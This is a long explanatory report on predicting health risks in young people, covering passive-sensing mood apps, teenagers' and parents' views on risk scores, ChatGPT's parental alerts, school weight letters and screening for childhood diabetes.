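A pupil filling in the IDEA questionnaire can see that it includes questions about abuse, and she can lie, skip them or stop. With passive sensing, her phone collects data without asking her any questions. It might record that she has stopped going to football, stays in at weekends and uses her phone at three in the morning. She might not mind anyone knowing any one of these facts, but together they suggest depression, which she may not have told anyone about or even noticed.

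Consent is also harder to give in advance. A girl who agrees in September to share her typing does not know what she will write after a break-up in March. She could switch the app off then, but she would have to remember it was running, and a parent who gets the alerts might ask why she turned it off.

The data also includes information about people other than the user. EARS limits this by recording only what its user types, not the messages she receives, and researchers cannot identify whom she is writing to. But if she types "so sorry your mum's cancer is back", she still gives them information about a family that never agreed to take part. An app that also read incoming messages would collect far more such information, and location data can show when a whole household is away.

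The EARS study team encrypted the data and allowed only its own members to see them. Ksana Health, a company involved with the app, had no access. These are good protections for research, but an app that sends alerts has to share some information outside a research team. An alert also reveals part of what led to it, as the IDEA score's label does. A father who reads that his daughter's language suggests a low mood knows she has written something unhappy, and may demand to see it. Teenagers who expect this could write more carefully or use another device, which would make the predictions less accurate.

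### What 7,337 British teenagers chose

The largest study of what young people think about this, *Tracing Tomorrow* (Pavarini, Lyreskog and colleagues, 2024), analysed the choices of 7,337 people aged 16 to 18 in the UK who played an online video game in early 2020. The player is a few weeks from final school exams when the family doctor writes to warn them of a risk of depression. The player then goes through scenes with friends, teachers and a social media platform, and picks one of a few responses in each.

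About 76% of players would tell either their parents or their best friend, 2% would post the letter on Snapchat and 23% would keep it to themselves. Parents were the most popular choice, though the young advisers who helped design the game warned that parents sometimes dismiss such worries as teenage angst.

Schools and technology companies did less well:

- About half of the players would sign up for mental health tracking by an educational institution.
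- When a social media platform sent an unrequested notification about their risk, about half were willing to keep the service. Another 31% chose to stop all notifications, delete their history and refuse tracking, while 15% would give the platform more data to improve its predictions.
- When the doctor passed the result to the school without asking, 44% saw a breach of confidentiality, and a further 20% thought the school should not be told about someone who was not actually depressed. Only 37% approved, and about half of those wanted the information to stay with the school's health staff.

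Players were more willing to accept help from a school than surveillance by one. About 60% would accept a teacher's offer of support, and most of those wanted to talk to someone one to one. Few chose an app. This weakens the case for the Columbia team's planned intervention, which is an app, but the game made players choose between an app and a person, and a real teenager could have both.

Pavarini and colleagues also report that the risk information made 62% of players less confident in their exam performance, while 17% thought it could help them prepare. The 62% seems to include players who thought they might "have to work harder to pass now", a milder reaction than expecting to fail everything. Most players (70%) still felt able to help a friend who got the same letter.

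The players made choices in a story, and none received a real prediction. They were not a representative sample, since 71% were female, and 31% dropped out before the end. They also played just before the COVID-19 pandemic and almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, so teenagers' views may have changed. Even so, the doubts about schools match the group's smaller 2022 study, in which far more pupils said they would share social media data with the health system than with their school.

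The game also let the player decide whether to tell anyone, so the 76% does not show support for automatic alerts to parents. A girl who would tell her mother herself may still object to an automatic alert reaching her mother first. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a Twitter tool that let users monitor each other's mental health, and suspended it after nine days because of a public backlash over privacy.

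### Who should hear about a bad few days

Prompting the teenager directly is the fastest response, and nobody else needs to know about it. The AAU article gives the example of someone who feels fine at a weekly therapy appointment but is struggling a few days later. An app could then suggest a walk, a plan with a friend or a break from social media. If the prediction is wrong, the suggestion is harmless.

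Prompts are more likely to do harm if the app sends them only when it predicts a low mood. A teenager would soon learn that a message about going for a walk means the app has predicted a low mood, and she might start to expect one too. Developers could prevent this by sending some of the same suggestions on ordinary days. Frequent questions about mood might also affect mood. *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Smartphone and Wearable Assessment Protocol for Adolescents* calls this an open question, although its participants, who had depression, did not get meaningfully worse over the study.

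There is little evidence on whether a prediction improves the timing of such help. BBRF's *Putting Digital Technologies to Work in Improving Mental Health*, an article from an American charity that funds psychiatric research, describes a study of whether a free mindfulness app could help adolescents spend less time dwelling on negative thoughts. The study tests the app's exercises, but not whether they work better on days when a model predicts a low mood.

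A microrandomised trial is better suited to questions about timing. Researchers randomise each person at every moment when a prompt could be sent, rather than assigning them to a group once. The same teenager therefore gets a prompt on some occasions and not on others, and the researchers compare how she feels after occasions with and without one. Wierzba, Schick and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Psychological Resilience and Well-Being in Youth*, applied this design to phone-based exercises for young people.

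To test a mood model this way, researchers would randomise prompts both on days when the model predicts low mood and on days when it does not. If the prompts helped equally on both kinds of day, the app could send them at random without access to the teenager's messages.

**Parents** can do things an app can't, such as sitting with a child or cancelling a stressful plan. They are the obvious people to call if there is immediate danger. The case for alerting them is much weaker when the forecast is of a bad mood, which most teenagers get over without help. With the invented figures above, a parent would get 36 false warnings in 200 days, and each could start an argument about what the teenager had typed. As with Orygen's model, the parent may also be contributing to the teenager's problems.

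A therapist can put the data in context for a teenager already in treatment. *Measuring activation during behavioral activation therapy* tracked adolescents in a therapy that encourages people with anhedonia, a loss of interest or pleasure, to do more rewarding things. Those who spent less time at home and visited more places also reported being more active, but the distance they travelled was not related to how active they reported being. A therapist could use that record to check whether the treatment was changing what a patient did during the week. Short-term alerts fit less well into clinical work. If the therapist reads an alert at the next weekly appointment, the three days it covered are already over. Few services have staff to read alerts on a Saturday night, and most teenagers have no therapist to receive them.

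The app could also alert nobody until it has produced several warnings in a row. If each day's errors were independent, a specificity of 80% would produce three false warnings in a row only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But three correct warnings in a row would occur only 42% of the time, so the app would miss more of the real problems. Errors are also not independent, since an exam week could make a cheerful pupil's messages look gloomy for five days in a row. And the low mood that the first warning predicted may already have arrived by the third morning.

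Waiting therefore suits a slow decline better than a sudden crisis. For a forecast of low mood, the reasonable order is to prompt the teenager first, let her choose in advance who else should be told if the pattern continues, and contact an adult without her agreement only when someone may be in danger.

### ChatGPT's notices to parents

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, already sends alerts of that last kind. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let a parent link their account to a teenager's. If automated systems detect signs that a linked teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out.

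The controls do not let parents read the teenager's conversations. OpenAI said it would share only the information a parent needs to keep the child safe. That protects some of the teenager's privacy, but a parent told of a serious concern can guess the subject, and the reviewers are strangers the teenager did not choose to confide in.

This system detects distress in what a teenager has just written to a chatbot, rather than estimating the probability that she will develop depression next week or next year. An alert to a parent is therefore easier to justify than one based on Columbia's forecasts, because the possible danger is immediate and the parent may be able to act that evening.

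OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that the system would sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, and argued that this was better than staying silent. It did not give a false-alarm rate, so parents could not know how likely an alert was to be correct. Human review should remove many of the jokes and exaggerations that Bloom and colleagues found, but it takes time, and delay matters more here than in any forecast. The system also covers only teenagers with linked accounts, and a teenager can unlink hers, although her parent is then told.

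## What adolescents and parents say about risk prediction tools

Few families have received a real score from a risk prediction tool, so researchers mostly ask young people and parents to imagine receiving one. They present an invented company, a mock-up or a short story, then ask whether participants would want to know their risk, who else could know it, who should tell them and when.

### Whether they want to know

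The 80 British pupils aged 16 to 18 in the 2022 study by Pavarini and colleagues gave the most enthusiastic answers. In a five-minute role-play on a school computer, an employee of a fictional company called Future Forecast offered to tell them their chances of facing mental health problems. The pupils ticked the conditions they wanted to test for and the data they would share, then interviewed each other in pairs. Of the 79 who answered the question about testing, 76 (96%) took the test. Anxiety, learning difficulties and depression were the most popular choices, and conduct problems and eating disorders were the least popular.

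About two-thirds of the pupils said a condition was relevant to their own lives, for example because of exam stress or family history, and about as many were simply curious. Only around a fifth mentioned being able to prevent a problem or prepare for it. Many people in the four-country IDEA interviews wanted risk to be predicted only if the problem could be prevented, but that rule would sometimes deny pupils like these a test they want for its own sake. However, the company in the pupils' study was fictional and they received no results, so they risked nothing by being curious.

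German children and adolescents were more selective when asked about untreatable illnesses. Reinhart, Kerth and colleagues (2026), in *Children and adolescents' views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare*, held focus groups with 58 participants aged 8 to 17 about two imagined apps, one that checks a child's development and one that monitors a chronic illness. Most wanted to hear about a problem only if it could be treated or prevented. The adolescents saw a big difference between a future cold and possible dementia. One pointed out that a person could worry for years about a disease and then die early in a car accident.

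The German participants also wanted a probability with every finding, and many thought an app should warn users even at a low probability if the disease was serious. One younger adolescent suggested a message from about 10%, with stronger warnings or a doctor's appointment at higher levels. A low threshold makes sense for a serious illness, but one this low unavoidably produces many false alarms, and the same groups wanted very accurate results so that false alarms would not frighten people.

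The 25 young people interviewed for *‘It is just a prediction; it’s, like, not fact’* thought a risk score for depression or anxiety could help or harm. A high score might prompt someone to look after themselves, or to treat every bad mood as a symptom, which one interviewee called "placebo-ing" yourself. Someone with early symptoms might feel that others finally believed them, while someone who had never thought about their risk might feel stigmatised. Several also found the idea of a score deterministic, and one said that a 90% chance of depression sounds as if it is pretty sure to happen.

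Parents were more hesitant about predictions about the distant future. In *Parents’ Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology*, Dutch focus groups discussed one model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and another that uses recordings of a premature baby's brain activity to predict later development. Parents welcomed the sepsis model, which they hoped would lead to earlier treatment, fewer invasive procedures and less unnecessary antibiotic use, but several did not want the long-term forecast.

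The two examples differ in more than timing, since doctors can treat sepsis within hours but often cannot prevent a disability. The parents may therefore have been reluctant about predictions that nobody can act on, rather than long-term predictions. Some would accept a long-term forecast if it helped them choose a treatment, which supports this interpretation. Asking parents about a distant illness that early treatment can prevent would have been a better test.

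An American survey from 2020 suggests that this caution extends beyond parents of premature babies. In *Parental Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence-Driven Precision Medicine Technologies in Pediatric Healthcare*, 804 parents rated how open they were to four uses of AI on a five-point scale. Risk prediction came last, averaging 3.1 compared with 3.8 for diagnosis, so these parents shared the Dutch parents' general doubt about prediction. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the averages may have changed since.

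### Why physical illness seemed easier to predict

In *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 American adolescents aged 13 to 17 about four invented tools. They used design fiction, in which people respond to stories about technology that may not exist yet. One tool, HealthRisk AI, compares a patient with the records of 30,000 others and calculates a risk score for illnesses such as flu or diabetes.

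Participants generally trusted the score, and several gave the 30,000 records as the reason. Most had relatives with conditions such as heart problems, high cholesterol or skin cancer, and they liked the idea of working with a doctor to avoid the same illness.

They had less faith in a score for mental health, arguing that people feel stress differently and live in different circumstances, so there is no common standard for measuring it. They also trusted the tool less for rare diseases, because it would have few cases to learn from. That concern is a good one, and it also applies to common illnesses when the dataset is small, as with the IDEA score.

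The first argument is weaker because predictions about physical illness are not always more accurate, even though doctors depend on what patients tell them to diagnose depression. Orygen's team, for example, tested its model against real suicide attempts, while SmartCHANGE's predictions have not yet been tested against real disease. Having many records does not guarantee accuracy either, since SmartCHANGE had many and its forecasts were weak. Teenagers would have a better reason to trust a score if the tool showed how often its past predictions had come true.

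Some participants also doubted that HealthRisk AI could assess a patient properly without information about their neighbourhood, family life and income. Developers can add such information, and Orygen's model does use parental income. But the more data a tool has about a teenager's life, the more it could reveal about them. The British interviewees, for example, thought phone data might give a more accurate picture than medical records, but they were less willing to share it.

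### Who else may know

Adolescents worried about their parents as well as hackers and companies. Another of Lee and colleagues' hypothetical tools writes a summary of each doctor's appointment. One participant feared that it would record a conversation about mental health and that the doctor would then tell a parent. In Germany, a younger adolescent imagined walking past a smoker in town. The app would detect nicotine and tell the parents, who would accuse their child of smoking.

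Many participants still wanted parents to have some access. All age groups in the German study agreed that a critical finding should automatically go to someone who could help. One of the youngest children argued that if a child keeps an illness secret, it may get worse while the parents can do nothing. Each age group thought its own age was about right for a child to take control of the data, so asking more children is unlikely to settle the age limit.

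The type of illness also matters, because a teenager who would share a food diary may still want to keep a depression score private. *From Efficiency to Meaning* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with 23 American adolescents aged 14 to 17 about coeliac disease, in which eating gluten damages the gut. They first imagined that their mother had the disease, then that they had symptoms themselves. Most wanted family members to share health data, and one wanted a phone alert if her mother accidentally ate gluten, so that she could fetch her. They were happy for AI to offer several next steps but wanted to choose between them. The workshops did not include risk scores, and much of the data discussed belonged to the mother.

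The British pupils made similar distinctions between kinds of data. Averaged across the items in each group, 70% would give Future Forecast psychological and social information such as school grades, and 67% would give biological data such as DNA. Only 31% would share digital data such as text messages and search history. In *Exploring the Views of Young People*, a web survey about mental health research, respondents were also less willing to share social media data than health data. Among those with a history of self-harm, respondents who had contacted health services were more willing to share health data than those who had not. A voluntary tool may therefore get the least data from young people who are not yet known to services.

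A model can infer sensitive information from data that do not seem private. Some of the American adolescents called sleep and exercise data "shallow" and did not mind if they leaked, but poor sleep was the strongest predictor in Duke's mental health model. Anyone asking for consent would first have to explain what the tool can infer from the data as well as what it collects.

In the role-play study, 94% of pupils would let the health system see their school records and 83% would let their school see their health records. But in the later video game by Pavarini and colleagues, most players objected when a doctor sent a depression risk result to the school. One likely reason for the difference is that the pupils were giving permission, while the doctor in the game had not asked for it. A prediction of depression may also feel more private than an ordinary health record.

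### Who should tell them, and when

Young people fairly consistently wanted a person involved. The British interviewees would let an algorithm calculate a score, but they wanted a health professional to confirm it and talk through the options. One said that an email recommending therapy was probably not the best way to break the news. In the HealthRisk AI interviews, participants wanted a doctor to check any medicine the tool prescribed. MediaSmarts' *Youth Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric Healthcare*, a Canadian consultation that included a survey of more than 300 young people, reports the same wish for human oversight. Its participants also wanted to know when AI was in use and to be able to refuse it, but the consultation covers healthcare AI in general and adds little on how to deliver a prediction.

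An older German adolescent thought that who delivers the news matters less than who helps afterwards. This is a problem for a system like SmartCHANGE, which can message a family before they have an appointment. It would also be a problem if a doctor explained a score well but then discharged the child.

Most of the German participants wanted the doctor to tell the parents first and the child afterwards. This order means an adult is ready to comfort an eight-year-old, but it could be dangerous for a sixteen-year-old whose IDEA score reveals that she has reported abuse at home. Doctors moderated the focus groups, and some participants may have been their patients, which could have made participants more likely to choose a doctor to give the news.

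The coeliac workshops suggest that older adolescents could learn their results before their parents do. Many participants wanted AI to help them organise their thoughts and decide how to start a difficult conversation with a trusted adult. A risk tool could give a sixteen-year-old her result with a professional present, then help her prepare to tell her parents. Some participants saw no need for AI help with that conversation because they could just talk to their mother.

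Opinions on timing were harder to reconcile. The German groups generally preferred early alerts, while the British interviewees wanted to opt in, choose how much they heard and accept support at their own pace. Some of the British interviewees wondered, though, whether a person at high risk might refuse help because of denial or low motivation. An automatic early alert takes away the choice to opt in unless the person has agreed to it beforehand.

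In *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, Dayal, Yang and colleagues (2025) presented interviewees with the case of a teenager whom a model has flagged as being at high risk of suicide. She doesn't know about the flag and is seeing a doctor about something else. One interviewee said that if a doctor spent the whole appointment on depression instead of a twisted ankle, it would feel as if the doctor wasn't listening. Another thought the alert could help someone who was too afraid to raise the subject. The doctor could accommodate both reactions by treating the ankle first and then asking whether the patient wants to talk about anything else.

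Dutch parents disagreed about when a hospital should tell them it was using AI. Some wanted to know on admission, and others only once the AI had influenced a decision. Most wanted to hear about the AI's results even in an emergency, but some feared that too much information would add to their stress. Asking each family at the start how much they want to know would be easier than finding one moment that suits everybody.

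### Where adolescents and parents disagree

Almost all the British pupils wanted a prediction about themselves, while several Dutch parents did not want a long-term one about their child. The pupils chose which common mental health problems to ask about, whereas the parents were imagining a disability in a newborn baby, so the difference does not show that teenagers are more willing than parents to learn about risk. The parents also feared that knowing would change how they treated the child, which is not a concern for someone learning their own risk.

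Parents and adolescents disagreed more directly about access. Dutch parents wanted information about the AI's results and a more equal role in medical decisions, while many adolescents wanted to control what their parents could see. Newborns cannot keep secrets or make decisions, so full access for parents makes sense at first, but a fifteen-year-old would find it intrusive. German participants thought parents could usefully check what a child enters into an app, but some adolescents feared that parents would share too much of their data.

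Adolescents and parents both worried that a score would count for more than what they knew themselves. One Dutch parent had sensed that her baby was ill with pneumonia although the hospital monitors had raised no alarm. Other parents feared that doctors would believe a computer over a parent. Young people in Britain worried that they would doubt their own feelings if a score did not match their experience.

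To find disagreements within families, researchers would have to ask parents and their own children about the same tool. *Adolescent, Parent and Provider Perceptions of a Predictive Algorithm*, by Davis, Dysart and colleagues, comes closer than most studies. It reports interviews with nine adolescents and 12 parents about an algorithm for identifying suicide risk in primary care. Many participants had privacy concerns but thought the algorithm could be useful. Parents who had experienced a child's suicidal thoughts or behaviour were more open to it as a result, so a family's history may affect views as much as whether the respondent is a parent or a child.

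### Who answered, and what they could only imagine

| Study | Participants | How they joined |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, HealthRisk AI | 16 adolescents, 14 of them girls | Mainly through summer programmes on health careers |
| Lee and colleagues, coeliac disease | 23 adolescents, average age 16 | Mainly through summer programmes, some on health careers |
| *‘It is just a prediction; it’s, like, not fact’* | 25 people aged 16 to 25, average age 21 | Mostly through social media |
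| Pavarini and colleagues, role-play | 80 pupils, 59 of them girls | Volunteered at six state schools |
| Reinhart and colleagues | 58 young people, only 10 of them under 12 | Through a hospital, two schools and private contacts |
| *Parents’ Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology* | 18 parents, 16 of them mothers | Through a patient and parent organisation |

Teenagers who spend part of their summer learning about health careers probably trust doctors more than most teenagers do. The British interviewees were mostly adults, and 14 of the 25 had experience of a mental health condition. The interviews excluded anyone in acute distress, a reasonable precaution that left out some of the people a score might affect most. The nine patients in Dayal and colleagues' study had an average age of 22.8, even though the proposed tool was for paediatric care. These studies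 provide very little evidence of how a ten-year-old would react.

Small samples are less of a problem when the aim is to find design faults. One adolescent's story about the passing smoker is enough to show that families need a way to challenge an app's conclusion. The interviews also support letting people choose what to test for and who receives the result before the tool calculates anything, and having a professional available when the result arrives. A low-risk result should come with a clear statement that the person can still get help.

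These answers are much less reliable as forecasts of what people will do. Pupils in the role-play could take the test without a parent's consent, and Pavarini and colleagues cite research showing that adolescents are less willing to try digital mental health programmes when they need that consent. Probably fewer than 96% would take a real test that required it. People don't always follow through on much smaller commitments either. In Dayal and colleagues' study, 22 patients and caregivers expressed interest in an interview, but only ten gave one.

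How researchers describe a tool can also influence the answers. The British team described risk prediction as producing a score or label, and the interviewees mostly talked about being "high risk" or "low risk". They might have raised different objections to an app that offered advice without putting anyone in a category.

None of these studies can show how often a real prediction would cause harm, because nobody in them received one, and people may cope better or worse than they expect. Even if participants had received real predictions, groups this small would easily miss uncommon harms. If a prediction seriously harmed one person in 100, a random group of 25 would have a 78% chance of including nobody who was harmed, but a programme that gave predictions to 10,000 children would seriously harm about 100.

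## Letters telling families that a child is overweight

Schools in England and parts of the United States weigh children and write to their parents about the result. These programmes use no AI, but the families receive a real message about their own child, unlike the people interviewed about risk prediction tools. Researchers have also tested the effects of these letters in experiments.

The letters are based on body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A healthy BMI changes as a child grows, so schools compare each child with a reference group of the same age and sex. A girl at the 85th percentile has a higher BMI than 85% of that group.

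### The California trial

By 2013, 25 American states required schools to measure pupils' BMI and 11 required them to report it to parents, though there was little experimental evidence that this helped. *Effect of School-Based Body Mass Index Reporting in California Public Schools* (Madsen, Thompson and colleagues, 2021) describes the Fit Study, the first randomised trial of the practice in the United States. The trial assigned 79 schools to three groups.

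| Group | Schools | Weighed pupils | Parents received a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 27 | Yes | Yes |
| Screening only | 27 | Yes | No |
| Control | 25 | No | No |

The trial ran from 2014 to 2017 and enrolled 28,641 pupils who started in grades 3 to 7, or roughly ages 8 to 13. School staff weighed them each spring, and the researchers posted the reports the following October. A family could get up to two reports during the study. Pupils at or above the 95th percentile were classed as "overweight", and those between the 85th and 95th as "at risk for overweight". The report had colour-coded results and pictures of healthy habits for the whole family. The team had designed it with 79 Californian parents, who asked for plenty of pictures and no stigmatising language (Thompson, Linchey and Madsen, 2015, *Critical Elements of a School Report to Parents on Body Mass Index*).

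The reports had no effect on weight. The main analysis covered 6,534 pupils who started at or above the 85th percentile, and compared schools that sent reports with schools that only weighed pupils. After two years, the change in BMI differed between the two groups by 0.005 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.03). For a typical eleven-year-old, either end of that interval is well under a kilogram.

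Average scores fell by about 0.05 standard deviations in both groups. A school that looked only at its own pupils would have seen a small improvement after the letters went out and might have attributed it to the letters.

In a random sample of parents, 54% remembered getting a report after the first mailing and 70% after the second. Only one in five were surprised by the result, so most families learned nothing new from it. Madsen and colleagues also cite a trial of more than 2,700 Mexican pupils that found no effect on weight after five months. A New York City study that compared children just above a cut-off with nearly identical children just below it also found no effect.

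### Being weighed and being written to

Madsen and colleagues tested whether weighing itself did harm by comparing pupils in the two groups of schools that weighed them with pupils in the control schools. After two years, the weighed pupils' satisfaction with their own weight had fallen by 0.11 points more on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one pupil in nine moving down a step. The weighed pupils also reported slightly more talk about weight among their peers after one year, but not after two. Teasing by other pupils did not change.

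One result was in the opposite direction. The researchers counted how many of three weight-loss methods each pupil reported using (dieting, skipping meals and eating very little). After a year, this count had fallen by 0.06 more in the schools that weighed pupils than in the control schools.

The paper concludes that BMI reports may reduce students' satisfaction with their weight, but this analysis can't show that. It combines schools that weighed students and sent reports with schools that only weighed them, so being weighed could by itself explain the whole drop in satisfaction. Testing the effect of the reports would require comparing satisfaction between the two groups of schools.

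To assess families' behaviour, the researchers compared the reporting schools with the other two groups combined. The reports did not change how often families teased children about their weight. However, among the roughly 5% of pupils who considered themselves very overweight, families' encouragement to diet rose by 0.44 points more in the reporting schools after two years, on a four-point scale, with a wide confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.82. Family talk about weight fell for these pupils, so the reports may have led families to replace general remarks with pressure to diet.

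No effect on stigma appeared consistently at both one and two years, and with this many outcomes a few would probably reach statistical significance by chance. The trial makes a large average harm unlikely. It provides much less evidence about brief or rare harm, because pupils answered the survey at least six months after being weighed and the questions did not cover diagnosed eating disorders.

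In *Adolescents' Experiences with Being Weighed at School*, a Norwegian interview study, three of the eight girls linked school weighing to the start of a diagnosed eating disorder. One girl felt bad about her weight after hearing her friends' lower numbers, even though a nurse had told her she was underweight. Interviews can't establish how common such harm is, or whether the three girls would have become ill anyway. They do show that a reassuring result can hurt too, and that schools have to keep children's weights private.

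### What English parents read

England's National Child Measurement Programme weighs children in reception (ages 4 to 5) and year 6 (ages 10 to 11). It covers about 17,000 schools, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *National Child Measurement Programme* (2014), a guidance page last updated in July 2026. It mainly produces statistics for planning services. Parents can withdraw their child, but not replying counts as consent.

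The letters have become much gentler. In 2010–11, they told parents of the heaviest children that their child was "very overweight" and that "Doctors call this clinically obese". They also mentioned high blood pressure, early signs of type 2 diabetes, heart disease and some cancers. In December 2023, the Department of Health and Social Care replaced its templates after reviewing research on weight feedback and consulting parents. The current version describes the child as "above the expected weight range for their age, sex and height".

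The current letter stresses that the measurement describes a single day. It assures parents that nobody has given the result to the child or school staff, and lets parents decide whether to tell the child. It also links to a video on how to talk about weight. In 2024 the Department of Health and Social Care suggested that parents might feel that telling the child "could be more negative than positive", but it later removed that line.

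The gentler wording gives parents less information. They now get the same letter whether their child is just over the overweight threshold or severely obese. To learn if the child is classed as overweight or very overweight, they have to enter the measurements into an online calculator.

### How English parents responded

Falconer, Park and colleagues (2014), in *The benefits and harms of providing parents with weight feedback*, surveyed 1,844 parents before and after they received the older letters. Among parents of overweight or obese children, the share who recognised that their child was overweight rose from 21.9% before the letter to only 37.7% after it.

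After the letters, the share of obese children whose parents reported that they were active for at least an hour a day rose from 25% to 38%. Diet did not change, and children generally spent more time in front of screens. Frequent teasing rose from 4.3% to 10.6% among overweight children and fell from 19.0% to 14.3% among obese children, but both changes could easily be due to chance. Falconer and colleagues found no obvious harm, but their study had no comparison group, and only about one in ten of the invited parents completed it.

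*Parents' Responses and Reactions to the National Childhood Measurement Programme* reports that, in data from 2019 to 2021, 54.5% of parents of overweight children and 45.0% of parents of very overweight children said they had taken action. These figures are self-reported, and taking action doesn't necessarily change a child's weight.

The MapMe project tried to improve the letter by adding realistic pictures of children at different weights, so that parents could compare their own child with them. In its first trial, of about 300 overweight children, those whose parents got the pictures had a healthier weight a year later than those whose parents got the standard letter. The pictures had not made parents any better at recognising overweight, even though that was how they were supposed to work.

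However, Evans, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms and outcomes of a very low intensity intervention*, report that a larger trial, of 57,300 children, found no effect on BMI after a year. They studied 502 of those children in detail and found no effect on self-esteem, quality of life or attempts to eat less. Of the families in this smaller group who were offered the project's website, only 20 used it.

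That does not show that the standard letter was harmless, because every family in the trial received some letter about their child's weight. Only 3% of the invited families joined the detailed study, and the older children in it were less often very overweight than the older children in the full trial.

An improved letter led more families to use weight management services in a 2015 trial involving the parents of 2,642 overweight or very overweight children. Evans and colleagues reported the trial in *Improving child weight management uptake through enhanced National Child Measurement Programme parental feedback letters* (2019). All these English trials took place before the wording changed in December 2023, so they did not test the current letter.

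### Girls who were called "too fat"

Studies that followed children for years also raise concern about weight labels. In *Weight Labeling and Obesity* (2014), psychologists Jeffrey Hunger and Janet Tomiyama analysed records of 2,379 American girls. Girls who said at age 10 that someone had called them too fat had 1.66 times the odds of obesity at 19, after the researchers adjusted for initial BMI, race, family income and puberty. *Weight stigma and health behaviors* cites a study in which teenage girls labelled "too fat" showed more bulimic behaviour and unhealthy weight control, such as taking diet pills, five years later.

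Allowing for starting BMI is essential, since heavier girls attract more comments and are more likely to be heavy later. But it is not enough, because two girls with the same BMI at 10 may be gaining weight at different rates. Suppose 200 girls have the same BMI. 100 of them are gaining weight fast and have a 40% chance of obesity at 19, while the other 100 have a 10% chance. Relatives notice the rapid gain and call 60 of the first group too fat, compared with 30 of the second. Suppose also that these comments have no effect on the girls' later weight.

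| | Called too fat | Not called too fat |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining weight fast | 60 | 40 |
| Not gaining fast | 30 | 70 |
| Obese at 19 | 27 of 90 (30%) | 23 of 110 (21%) |

The odds of obesity are 27 to 63 among the girls called too fat and 23 to 87 among the rest, an odds ratio of 1.62. This is almost the same as the published figure, even though the label had no effect in this example.

This is confounding, where something that leads to the label also leads to the later weight. Parents' weight, family meals and conflict at home could also confound the results. In studies of disordered eating, a girl who is already unhappy with her body may be more likely to remember a hurtful remark. The label may still do harm, but a study that only observes labelled girls can't measure how much.

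### How a label might cause weight gain

Hunger and Tomiyama have also applied modified labelling theory to messages about weight. *Treatment Outcomes and Trajectories of Change in Patients Attributing Their Eating Disorder Onset to Anti-obesity Messaging* explains that, according to this theory, the words people use to describe someone become part of how that person sees herself, and so affect how she behaves. A girl who hears that she is too fat may feel ashamed and eat for comfort. She may also go on a strict diet, give it up and then overeat. Either way she could end up heavier, which would bring more comments about her weight.

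Researchers have tested some of these links much better than others.

| Proposed link | Evidence | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma leads to overeating | Laboratory experiments | People who were heavier, or thought they were, ate more high-calorie food for a short time |
| Teasing leads to disordered eating | Studies that followed adolescents | Teasing came before disordered eating, but confounding is possible |
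| A report leads parents to encourage dieting | Fit Study | An increase among pupils who thought they were very overweight, after two years only |
| Dieting leads to weight gain | Studies that followed adolescents | Dieters gained more, perhaps because they were already gaining |
| A report leads to weight gain | Fit Study | No difference over two years |

The last row is the best evidence on the whole chain, and it counts against a large effect from school reports. The theory could still be right about cruelty at home, because a report sent to a parent, who may forget it or never mention it to the child, is a much weaker label than a brother calling his sister fat every day.

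### The case for telling parents

Before the English letters arrived, only 14% of parents of overweight children and 35% of parents of obese children in Falconer and colleagues' survey recognised that their child was overweight. Public Health England's *National Child Measurement Programme 2016* (2016) attributes this partly to overweight having become so common that parents and even health professionals often cannot tell by looking whether a child's weight is healthy.

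Children who are overweight when they start school often don't grow out of it. *National Child Measurement* reports that, of children who were overweight in reception, about 27% had returned to a healthy weight by the end of primary school, 30% were still overweight, almost 30% had become obese and 13% had become severely obese. Parents who aren't told when their child is five may not find out until the child is eleven, when the problem is harder to reverse.

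These figures justify offering help, but they justify sending letters only if the letters lead to help that works. Madsen and colleagues argue that schools should not screen children to report results to families unless effective help is available. This is close to the demand for "no prediction without prevention" in the interviews about the IDEA depression score. The English template letter includes lines reserving the child a place at a local weight management service, but councils are instructed to delete them where no service exists, so families there get only the label and general advice.

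Shaltout, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *International consensus on adolescent metabolic health*, strongly recommend checking adolescents' BMI every year, in schools, clinics or community settings, but rate the evidence for this as low quality. A better defence of the letters is that a school that has weighed a child owes the parents the result if they want it, though this supports only giving the result to parents who ask, as some English areas have done, and not sending it to every family.

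### What carries over to an AI risk message

A message about risk has little effect by itself, even when it is accurate, carefully worded and about the parent's own child. Developers of AI tools should therefore not assume that better predictions will make families healthier. Parents who received a weight category did not end up with healthier children, which also supports SmartCHANGE's choice to keep risk figures out of the child's app.

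The design of the Fit Study would suit a trial of depression risk scores. Researchers could randomly assign schools so that some pupils complete a depression questionnaire and receive their risk, some complete it without receiving a result, and some do neither. Comparing the three groups would separate the effect of being asked about abuse or sadness from the effect of being told the score. Researchers should analyse distress separately in the two questionnaire groups to avoid the problem in the weight-satisfaction analysis.

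The Fit Study's reassuring results on harm are less transferable to predictions of future illness, because BMI describes a child's current size. BMI can mislead, for instance by making a muscular child look overweight, but parents can check it at home with scales and a tape measure, and again six months later. They have no similar way to check a predicted risk, so a false alarm could worry them for years.

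A child's size is also visible to everyone, including the child, which may be why four in five Californian parents were not surprised by their report. A prediction of depression in a cheerful twelve-year-old would surprise the whole family. It could prompt them to act where a weight letter did not, or it could frighten them more. Trials of weight letters cannot show which is more likely, because most parents already expected the message.

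## Screening children for early type 1 diabetes

Type 1 diabetes develops when the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin, the hormone that controls blood sugar. Type 2 diabetes is a different disease, more closely linked to weight and habits. In type 1, the immune attack starts months or years before a child feels ill and produces antibodies that a blood test can detect. Several countries now test healthy children for these antibodies. The programmes don't depend on AI, but like an AI warning, they can give parents unexpected news about a future illness in a child who seems well.

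### What the antibodies show

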